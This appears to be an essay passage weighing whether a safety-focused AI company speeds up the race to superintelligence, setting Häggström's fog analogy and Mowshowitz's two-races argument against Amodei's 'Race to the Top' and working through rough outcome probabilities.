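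In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85, and says the only safe choice is to stop the car. The comparison is persuasive if only one company is building AGI, but if several are competing, one company that stops may not stop the others.

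Amodei replies that careful developers improve the whole field, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt a safety technique once a company has published it. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Some evidence supports his view. Eleven other companies adopted safety policies after Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did.

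But Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, even though it gives a company more influence over its rivals. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one toward better safety practices and the other toward superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are far from adequate, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the faster race to superintelligence.

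A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave rough numbers for the case in favor of taking part. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if the careful company builds superintelligence first, and 60% of the time if anyone else does. The chance of a good outcome is then 60% if the careful company stays out, and 70% if it takes part and has an even chance of winning.

That gain disappears if the company's participation speeds up the race enough to lower both figures by ten points, to 70% and 50%. The average is then 60%, the same as if it had stayed out. So the argument depends on whether a careful company does more to improve its rivals' safety practices than to increase their speed, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either. The people making the estimate also have a strong financial interest in believing their company is the careful one.

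Amodei has written that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not specify what evidence would change his mind, who else at Anthropic could make that judgment, or how the company would meet its $895 billion in commitments after stopping. OpenAI's 2018 promise, by contrast, included an example of when it might apply.
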